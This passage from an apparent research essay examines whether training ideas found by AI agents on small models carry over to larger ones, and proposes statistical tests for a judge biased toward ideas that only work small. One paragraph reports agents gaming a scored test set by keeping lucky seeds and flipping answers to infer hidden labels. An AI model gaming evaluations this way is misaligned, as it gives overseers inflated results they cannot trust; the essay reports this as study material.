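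But the test model was larger than both of the earlier ones, so the trend the agent described would put the rate below 0.00069, at about 0.0004 if the trend continued. The extra tokens would have to raise that almost fivefold to justify the agent's choice. The agent returned to the rate that had worked best for a model half the size. That was sensible here, but it does not show that the agent can follow a trend beyond the sizes it has seen.

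## Methods found by AI agents and then tried on larger models

Guo and colleagues' agent chose from settings that researchers had already tested. In two 2026 projects, AI agents thought up their own changes, tested them on small models and kept what worked. People then tried some of the results on larger models. Nobody trained the agents on these results, so the projects show whether ideas selected in small runs carry over to larger models, but not what a judge trained on such runs would learn.

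### A weak model as teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable model on labels from a less capable one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. On the main dataset, the student had to pick the better of two chat replies. The score was the performance gap recovered:

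PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on the test data, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the ceiling were 80 percent, the student would score 64.6 percent at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4 percent at a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. This was affordable because the models were small, so each training run took less than two hours.

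The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided the search. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others flipped individual answers and used the change in score to work out the correct labels. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected, but scores obtained through repeated submissions still need confirmation on other data.

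Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, gives results for two more datasets, in which the student judged whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The researchers could retune each method's settings but not change the method. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the student's judgment before training, which was much weaker on code. The models were the same size as before, so this failure came from the data, not scale.

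### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, again using preferences between chat replies. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its score on the small models as 0.78. The report describes no production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

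The method treats the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, using three wordings and both orders, and measures how strongly the student leans each way. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(answer | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | answer) · P(answer)

P(answer) comes from how strongly the student favors each reply. Suppose the teacher is right 70 percent of the time and prefers reply A. If the student gives A a 10 percent chance, the rule gives A a 21 percent chance, and the label changes to B. If the student gives A a 45 percent chance, the rule gives A a 66 percent chance, and the label stays A.

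On the production data, the student's leanings were too weak to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect this happened because they made the model answer with a single token, without reasoning first. The model's larger size is probably not the cause, since a method that depends on the student's own judgment should work better with a more capable student. The researchers expect ideas of this kind to work on large models and possibly fail on small ones.

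However, the trial covered only one method, and it changed the model, the dataset and the training system at once. It therefore doesn't show why a method with a large gain on small models brought no clear gain in production. The result was also within the noise, so a small real gain is possible.

### Autoresearch and a deeper language model

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. In it, a program of about 630 lines trains a small language model on one GPU for five minutes. An agent edits the program, runs it, and keeps the change if the validation loss falls. A person writes only a text file of instructions.

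In one public session, according to the website Garry's List, the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. Most of these adjusted settings, such as changing learning rates, using a smaller batch and lengthening the cool-down at the end of training. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to something like hyperparameter tuning.

Karpathy also ran a private version on the 12-layer model in nanochat, his open-source project for training small chat models. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, and his notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* say they "easily translated" to it. The leaderboard lists how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, an average of 22 tests. The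 time fell 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

The improvement in CORE score was larger than the run-to-run variation. Seven runs of the previous version averaged 0.2571, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690, even though they used 8 percent fewer tokens per parameter. If both versions vary equally, the difference is about four standard errors. Validation loss, which Karpathy considers less noisy, was almost the same at 0.7181 bits per byte against 0.7185.

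The repeated runs matter because a long search can accumulate lucky results. If none of 700 changes had any effect, an agent that kept every change beating the baseline by two standard deviations would still keep about 16. Some of the kept changes were probably lucky results. A commenter on a GitHub session report quoted Karpathy as saying that the gain from a 5 percent warm-up "did NOT reproduce" in a later session. But 20 lucky results would not have made the deeper model faster, so at least some of the changes carried over to it.

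The two models differ about fivefold in size. The 12-layer version has 286 million parameters (Hugging Face, *d12_optimized_286m_seed1*), and the 24-layer version has 1.38 billion (Hugging Face, *nanochat-d24*, 2026). If each private run took five minutes on one GPU, as in the public version, the leaderboard run used about 170 times as much GPU time. That would be the largest increase in compute after which anyone has reported a clear gain in either project.

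The gain may still have shrunk on the larger model. On the AdamW curve that Moonshot fitted for its Muon comparisons, an 11 percent saving in compute corresponds to a loss reduction of about 0.6 percent. In the public session on GitHub, the agent cut the loss of its small model by 2.8 percent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. But that session used a different model and different changes, and part of its gain probably came from tuning the settings to a five-minute budget.

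### A setting that reversed with size

nanochat also had help that many ideas lack. As nanochat's documentation explains, the program adjusts the learning rate, batch size and weight decay automatically when a user increases the depth. Karpathy also accepts changes to the leaderboard only if they are general enough to work at other depths.

The rule for batch size came from a mistake about scale. Karpathy had tuned a batch of about 0.5 million tokens on the 12-layer model and used it for a 26-layer one. He later found that the larger model trained better with 1 million, and doubling the batch helped cut the leaderboard time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. In the public autoresearch session, the agent had instead halved the batch to about 0.26 million, which gave the small model more updates within its time limit.

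A judge rewarded on five-minute runs would learn to favor smaller batches, which is a small, clear case of scale bias. Developers can correct this bias with a formula because they know roughly how the best batch size changes with depth, but they have no such formula for a new architecture or training objective.

In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to take ideas from the nanoGPT speedrun. The agent went beyond tuning settings and added new architectural parts, and the time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. But people had already tested the ideas it drew on in a contest on small models.

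The largest recent improvement on the leaderboard came from changing the training text, which the agent could not do. A user found that nanochat learned faster from a dataset called ClimbMix, and the record time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, although the new record also used a shallower model. Karpathy had tried three other datasets, and each made the results worse.

### Independent runs

Independent users have repeated the search for improvements more often than they have tested those improvements on larger models. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran 37 experiments overnight on a model for company data and gained 19 percent, but does not mention a test on a larger model. The developer of the *nanochat-d24* model trained the version with the agent's changes at 24 layers but did not train the earlier version for comparison.

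The New Guard ran its own search on one GPU and then removed parts of the recipe one at a time. Replacing Muon with AdamW raised the loss by 0.171 bits per byte, more than twice the combined effect of the other listed parts. The tiny model and the plain AdamW baseline probably exaggerate Muon's advantage, because its gain was much smaller in the comparisons on larger models.

METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, counts autoresearch's speed-ups among anecdotal evidence of AI accelerating research. That description is fair, because the evidence is a single transfer that the tool's author carried out on his own code.

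### Overfitting to a dataset or scale bias

An idea that disappoints on a larger model may have been too closely fitted to its first dataset, or it may lose value with size. Let g(model, data) be the gain from an idea. When a developer moves from a small model on dataset A to a large model on dataset B, the lost gain splits into two parts:

g(small, A) − g(large, B) = [g(small, A) − g(small, B)] + [g(small, B) − g(large, B)]

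The left bracket measures overfitting to the dataset, which a developer can check without training a large model. The right bracket measures the effect of scale. For the Sonnet 4 trial, Wen and colleagues report the total loss of gain but not how much came from each effect. Running the same method on the production data with the 4-billion-parameter student would have separated the two.

Autoresearch's leaderboard runs used the same text, benchmark and hardware before and after the agent's changes, so the 11 percent gain gives little evidence about whether the changes would help on other data.

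In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested their agents' methods on both new data and larger models. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

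The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks per behavior. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single dataset.

On all ten behaviors, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied one strong method for each behavior to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gain on the unseen benchmark persisted. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. At these sizes, fitting too closely to one dataset was a bigger problem than scale, and varied tests reduced overfitting.

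The evidence for transfer is limited. A factor of 4.7 is small, and the researchers chose which methods to try on the larger models by their score on the unseen benchmark, which favors ideas that generalize. Their check for lost abilities was also loose, catching only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points on an instruction-following test. Scores on that test fell for all ten behaviors, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

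| Search | Model used in the search | Larger model | Result on the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 4 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4, size unpublished | +0.5 points, within the noise |
| Reducing bad behavior | 2 to 7 billion | 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Gains persisted for all ten behaviors |
| autoresearch | 286 million | 1.38 billion | 11 percent less training time |

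### Searching at the target size

Some ideas can be tested directly on large models. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter model, and both groups reduced the ten behaviors together. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

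This is possible because the expensive pretraining is already finished, and each attempt adds only a short period of further training. Testing a change to pretraining requires training a new model for every attempt. Scale bias is therefore a more serious concern when judging pretraining ideas than when choosing short training methods for a finished model. Chen and colleagues expect even these searches to slow down if harder failures appear only after an agent has worked for days.

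### What searching leaves open about a trained judge

Both projects tried only ideas that had won on small models when they moved to larger ones. About 680 of autoresearch's 700 experiments led to no kept change, and Karpathy's notes don't mention rerunning any of them at 24 layers, where some could have helped. Wen and colleagues write that directions involving reinforcement learning and in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. Karpathy expects laboratories to "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", much like the staged tests that produced Lion. That process would still drop ideas at the start if they work only on larger models.

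Karpathy reported only a combined result for the 20 changes, so we also can't tell which of them helped the deeper model. A few large gains could have hidden several losses. A study of scale bias needs to measure the effect of each change at both sizes, including changes that hurt the smaller model.

When Wen and colleagues gave all nine weak-to-strong agents the same open instructions, the agents quickly settled on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. Si and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in a model they trained on results. Because the weak-to-strong agents narrowed without such training, a lack of variety is not enough to show that rewards from small runs taught a model to prefer certain ideas.

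Wen and colleagues question whether AI researchers need good judgment, since trying many different ideas may work as well. Their result supports this for cheap experiments, but a laboratory can't replace judgment with hundreds of attempts when each pretraining run costs millions of dollars.

They also suggest training future agents on the complete logs of such searches, including failures. A judge trained on the weak-to-strong logs would learn that reinforcement learning and in-context learning rarely help with this problem, but all the evidence would come from a student with 4 billion parameters.

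## Detecting a preference for ideas that only work small

The studies of trained judges measured how good the judges' choices were, mostly near the scale the judges were trained on. They did not measure whether gains from the ideas a judge prefers shrink more with scale than gains from the ideas it rejects. Four tests could show whether this happens, but three require measuring gains at more than one scale.

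### Comparing favorites with rejects

The most direct test follows a random sample of ideas through several sizes:

1. The developer draws ideas at random from a large pool, including ideas the judge dislikes, and records the judge's score for each one before running anything.
2. The better-scored half become the favorites and the rest the rejects.
3. The developer runs every idea and the baseline at three sizes, such as 1, 10 and 100 times the proxy compute, and tunes the settings at each size.
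4. The developer fits a line to each idea's three gains and compares the average slope of the favorites with that of the rejects.

If the judge has learned to prefer ideas that only work small, its favorites should have lower slopes.

With three evenly spaced sizes, the fitted slope is half the difference between the gains at the largest and smallest sizes, so the middle result doesn't affect it. The middle result still helps check whether a straight line fits, because on a straight line the first gain minus twice the second plus the third equals zero. For an idea that gains 0, 0 and 4 points, this sum equals 4, which suggests that the idea may start to work only above some threshold. The check is noisy for a single idea, so it works better as an average over a group of ideas.

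Luck in the proxy runs can make a judge appear to prefer ideas that only work small. Suppose no idea's gain changes with scale, and both the true gains and the noise in a proxy run have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the favorites are the half of the ideas that did best in one proxy run, luck will have raised their measured gains by an average of 1.1 points and lowered the rejects' by the same amount. Reusing that run to estimate slopes over a tenfold increase in scale would make the favorites' slope 2.3 points lower than the rejects', although all the true slopes are zero. The developer can avoid this by choosing ideas the judge did not see in training and running new proxy experiments.

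A real difference in slopes can also be harmless. If every gain shrinks by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in size, the favorites lose more points only because they started higher, and the judge's ranking stays correct. So the developer also has to check whether the favorites still beat the rejects at the largest size.

### How many ideas the comparison takes

A standard formula gives the number of ideas needed in each group:

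n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / (δD)²

Here δ is the difference in slope between favorites and rejects, D is the number of decades between the smallest and largest size, and σ is the residual spread, the standard deviation of the change in gain among ideas in the same group. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and finds a real difference 80 percent of the time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when no model predictions are available.

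To detect a slope difference of 0.5 points per decade of scale with a residual spread of 1 point, a developer needs about 63 ideas per group over one decade, or 16 per group over two. Fewer are needed over two decades because the gap between the groups grows with scale while the spread stays the same.

However, the spread may also grow with distance, as it does if true slopes vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per decade. The table compares the two cases. The GPU-hours are based on using the 45-hour run of a 486-million-parameter model from Lin and colleagues as the smallest run. They include only the smallest and largest sizes, without baselines.

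| Decades | Ideas per group, noise only | GPU-hours | Ideas per group, slopes also vary | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 62,000 | 79 | 78,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 145,000 | 32 | 291,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 631,000 | 23 | 2,072,000 |

The test over one decade needs the most ideas but the least compute, and would cost just under $900,000 at the GPU price Lin and colleagues use. Each extra decade makes the larger runs ten times as expensive, which outweighs the saving from testing fewer ideas. A developer who only wants to know whether slopes differ should therefore keep the sizes about one decade apart. A longer range costs more but shows whether the difference continues closer to the target scale.

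The meaning of a 1-point residual spread also depends on the unit. Wang and colleagues trained each baseline with three random seeds, and the results had standard deviations of about 0.005 bits per byte at both sizes of OLMo-3. If each idea's results vary as much, the difference between one run at the smaller size and one at the larger has a standard deviation of about 0.0075. With 63 ideas per group, the test could detect a slope difference of about 0.0037 bits per byte per decade, half the average gain of Lin and colleagues' trained proposer on OLMo-3. Running every idea four times at each size would halve the detectable difference but quadruple the compute.

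Existing records cover too narrow a range of compute for this test. Wang and colleagues' two OLMo-3 environments differ by less than 0.4 decades (a factor of about 2.5) in GPU-hours per run. Over that range, detecting the same slope difference with a spread of 1 point would take more than 400 ideas per group.

### Finding which kinds of idea the judge overrates

Comparing favorites with rejects gives one average, which can hide errors in opposite directions. To separate them, the developer can ask the judge to forecast the gain of each idea at each size, subtract the measured gain, and fit a regression to the errors:

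error = α + βs + γₖ + δₖs + noise

Here s is the number of factors of ten above proxy scale, and k is the kind of idea. The constant α is an error the judge makes about every idea, β is how that error grows with scale, and γₖ is an error specific to ideas of kind k, already present in small runs. The coefficient δₖ measures scale bias. If it is positive, the judge increasingly overrates ideas of kind k as models grow.

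For example, in Tay and colleagues' language-model results, a judge that expected the gaps between the tiny models to persist at the largest size would overrate the Evolved Transformer by 0.08 in loss and lightweight convolution by 0.23. Both designs use convolution, which suggests a positive coefficient for that kind of change, but two designs are far too few to estimate one.

The result depends on how the developer sorts the ideas, since opposite trends within a broad category such as hand-built structure could cancel out. Narrower categories need more ideas in total. The 40 possible changes in Lin and colleagues' library would be natural categories, but 63 ideas in each would mean 2,520 ideas. The developer must also fix the categories before seeing the results. With ten independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. Tightening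 the threshold to prevent this raises the requirement from 63 ideas per group to 107.

### Why ranking needs its own test

A regression on errors can still fail to detect a bad ranking. Suppose four ideas have true gains of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points, and a judge forecasts 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average absolute error is only 0.2 points, but the ranking is backwards.

*Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used small runs to predict the results of full training runs for Meta's recommendation models, which estimate whether a person will click on something. On one of these models, the small runs used 88 percent less compute, and their average error on 14 held-out ideas was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same baseline. Six of the ideas had effects larger than that variation, and the small runs ranked all six correctly.

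The team then tested four public recommendation models on a dataset of about 4 billion ad impressions. They scaled down each training run by halving the training data, the width of the model's embedding tables, the number of rows in those tables, or some combination. An embedding table stores a list of numbers for each category, such as a type of ad or device. They predicted the full-scale gains twice, once directly from the small run and once after a correction learned from earlier training curves. The table shows the average error for some of the results, as a multiple of the noise floor.

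| Model | What was halved | Error, direct | Error, corrected | Rank correlation, direct | Rank correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCN-v2 | Table rows | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| DCN-v2 | Table rows and data | 1.92 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| DeepFM | Table rows | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| DeepFM | Table rows and width | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| DLRM | Table rows and data | 4.57 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

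For DCN-v2 with half the table rows, the average error was well below the noise floor, but the rank correlation was 0.006, close to random. When both rows and data were halved on the same model, the correction cut the error by 71 percent but made the ranking slightly worse. For DLRM, the direct predictions were off by more than four times the noise floor, yet they ranked the ideas better than many of the accurate predictions did. Wesanekar and colleagues attribute the trouble with DCN-v2 to layers that multiply features together, which may make the model sensitive to how a developer shrinks it.

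These correlations are uncertain. With ten held-out ideas, a measured correlation of 0.006 is compatible with a true value from about −0.63 to 0.63. It takes about 30 ideas to reliably distinguish a true correlation of 0.5 from zero, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Even with 71 ideas, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether past records improved their forecaster's ranking on the larger OLMo-3 model. The estimated improvement was 0.06, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

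A developer usually cares most about the top of the ranking. Wang and colleagues measured performance there by having the forecaster pick three ideas from each group of 16 and recording the gain lost by missing the best one. On the Marin models, past records raised the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.50 but slightly increased the lost gain, from 0.00074 to 0.00079 bits per byte. To test for scale bias, a developer could have the judge pick ideas the same way and measure the lost gain at the larger size.

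Wesanekar and colleagues also suggest checking the proxy before relying on it. They keep a set of past ideas with known full-scale results, rerun those ideas with each method of shrinking the model, and advise rejecting any method that changes the sign of the gain for more than 15 to 20 percent of the ideas. The best method was different for each of the four public models. A developer who did this check before training a judge could remove some of the bias from the rewards.

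### Changing only the stated size

A developer can also begin testing a judge without training any models. The developer describes two ideas and a task, asks the judge which idea is better, and then asks again, increasing only the model size and token budget. Wang and colleagues' prompt could serve as a template, since it already states the model and the budget. A forecast from Claude Opus 5 costs about 40 cents, so a thousand pairs at two sizes, or 4,000 forecasts, would cost about $1,600.

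Judges trained at a single scale may give the same answer whatever the stated size, because using the size does not increase their reward. Answers can vary by chance, so the developer should repeat some questions with different wording but the same size, and count a change between sizes only if it is larger than the variation among these repeats.

If the answers change, the developer needs measured results to check whether they change in the right direction. On Karpathy's nanochat, for example, a good judge should prefer the smaller batch for a small model in a five-minute run and the larger batch for a 26-layer model. The developer should also vary model size and tokens per parameter separately, because these two factors moved Muon's speed-up in opposite directions.

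The score should separate pairs whose order reverses between the two sizes from pairs whose order stays the same. If one pair in ten reverses, a judge that ranks every pair correctly at the smaller size and ignores size will be right on 90 percent of pairs at the larger size. A judge that changes its answers too often would do better on the reversals and worse on the other pairs.

A judge could pass this test without understanding why an idea scales badly. For example, the rule "prefer the plainer design for large models" would give the right answer for lightweight convolution but the wrong one for equivariant force fields. Guo and colleagues' agent is a useful case because its prompt gives the size of each earlier experiment and instructs it to work out how the best settings change as experiments grow. Changing only the stated target size would show whether the agent follows the trend in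 the earlier results or mostly reuses a setting that worked before.

### Backtesting on known reversals

Past research is the easiest source of measured results. A developer can describe a choice using only the small-run results available at the time, ask the judge to choose for a larger model, and compare its answer with what researchers later found. Possible test cases include the early comparisons of ResNets with vision transformers, the 2020 and 2022 rules for dividing compute between parameters and text, and the force-field designs whose loss curves cross at 12 petaflops.

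The judge is a language model whose training data probably include the papers on these reversals, so it could answer correctly from memory, which wouldn't show how it would treat a new idea. Guo and colleagues left dataset names out of their descriptions to limit this leakage, but the idea itself is harder to disguise. For example, a description of a network that applies the same small filter at every position in an image is recognizable without the word "convolution". Reversals published after the judge's training data end are safer, as are a laboratory's unpublished results, but there are fewer of these, and some become unusable with each new judge because its training data are more recent.

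Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. If a judge's training data contain a well-known reversal and the judge still chooses the idea that won in small runs, it must strongly prefer that idea.

Published reversals are also an unrepresentative sample, because people tend to write about results that surprised them. A judge that always bet against the winner of the small run would score perfectly on a list of reversals. The list therefore needs a matching set of ideas that did better in small runs and stayed better at scale, such as placing normalization layers before each operation, which Lourie and colleagues found better at every size they tested. It also needs more cases than are easy to find in the literature. With only eight reversals, a judge that guessed at random would get six or more right about 14 percent of the time.

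### Correcting many small runs with a few large ones

All of these tests run into the same shortage of large runs. Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which a few expensive measurements have to correct many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that works however biased the predictions are. Applied to scale bias, the cheap prediction f is an idea's proxy gain and the expensive measurement Y is its gain in a larger run. A developer runs N ideas at proxy scale only and n other ideas at both sizes. The estimate of the average gain at the larger size is

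θ = (1/N)·Σ f(X̃ⱼ) − (1/n)·Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first term is the average proxy gain of the N ideas, written X̃ⱼ. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average amount by which the proxy overstated the gain for the n ideas, written Xᵢ. The 95 percent interval is

θ ± 1.96·√(σ²(f−Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ²(f−Y) is the variance of the overstatement and σ²(f) is the variance of the proxy gains.

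Suppose 1,000 ideas have an average proxy gain of 5 points with a standard deviation of 3. Another 50 ideas are run at both sizes, and their gains drop by an average of 3 points at the larger size, with a standard deviation of 2. The estimated average gain at the larger size is then 2 points, plus or minus 0.6. If gains at the larger size also have a standard deviation of 3, the 50 large runs alone would give an interval of plus or minus 0.8 points, and it would take about 100 large runs to match the precision of the combined estimate.

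Subtracting the same average correction from every idea's gain doesn't change the ranking, so it cannot fix a judge's preferences. The developer has to estimate a rectifier for each kind of idea. Suppose one kind gains an average of 5 points in proxy runs but loses 3 of them at scale, while another gains 4 and loses 0.5. The corrected gains are 2 and 3.5, so the second kind is the better choice. The ranking within each kind still doesn't change. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend the method to regression coefficients, so a developer could use it to estimate how gains depend on scale and kind together.

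The method assumes that the ideas run at both sizes come from the same distribution as the rest. Lin and colleagues' calibration runs would not meet this assumption, because the team chose the proposals with the highest forecasts, which tend to have the largest errors. A developer could instead give highly rated ideas a higher chance of a large run and all others a small chance, then weight the results to compensate. Weighting can't correct for ideas with no chance of a large run, including those that look useless in small runs.

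When proxy gains are poor predictors, the original method can be worse than using the large runs alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight λ on the predictions:

θ(λ) = (1/n)·Σ Yᵢ + λ·[(1/N)·Σ f(X̃ⱼ) − (1/n)·Σ f(Xᵢ)]

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the large runs, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The best λ depends on how the proxy gain varies with the gain at the larger size. If the two are negatively related, the best λ is below zero, so even a proxy that ranks ideas backwards can save some large runs.

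By a rule of thumb from Chen and colleagues, the correction reduces the number of large runs needed by a fraction of about the square of the correlation between predictions and measurements, provided there are many more predictions than measurements. In the earlier invented example, where ideas with large proxy gains tended to have lower slopes, the savings would shrink at larger scales, where a developer most needs them. Small runs would save about 75 percent of the large runs at 10 times the proxy's scale, 25 percent at 100 times, 4 percent at 1,000 times and none at 10,000 times.

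A developer might also want to train the forecaster on the same large runs used to correct it, but this would make the forecaster look too accurate. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a version that uses the same small set of measurements for both purposes without that distortion. They found it consistently more powerful than setting aside part of the data for training.

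Corrected gains could also become training rewards. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* applies a similar correction one scale down, using real runs to correct forecasts. In its analysis, bias in the forecasts limits how good the trained agent can become, however long it trains. To reduce this bias, the researchers run about 10 percent of the groups of proposals for real, and give those groups more weight when the forecasts become less accurate.

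The same design could use proxy runs for most proposals and larger runs for a tenth of them, but the larger runs would take a lot of compute. Of the 25,600 proposals in the earlier example, 2,560 would get larger runs. At ten times the proxy compute each, those runs would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours, as much as running every proposal at the small size. The developer would also need a separate correction for each kind of idea, as with the rectifier.

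### The largest run anyone has paid for

Every test described here compares a judge with measured gains, so none of them covers scales beyond the largest completed run. Suppose a developer runs 16 ideas per group over two decades and finds that the favorites' slope is 0.5 points per decade lower, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.15 to 0.85. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 4.4 decades above Lin and colleagues' largest proxy run. If the slopes stayed constant, the favorites would lose between 0.7 and 3.7 points more than the rejects at that size. If the slopes changed, the true figure could fall outside that range. The test would also miss an idea that starts to work only at 30 billion parameters.

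Running those 32 ideas at 70 billion parameters would take about 35 million GPU-hours and cost around half a billion dollars. A laboratory that can afford only one run of that size can still record the judge's forecasts beforehand and compare them with the result. Each such run would add one data point at the top of the size range, but only for ideas that the judge or the people using it had already chosen.
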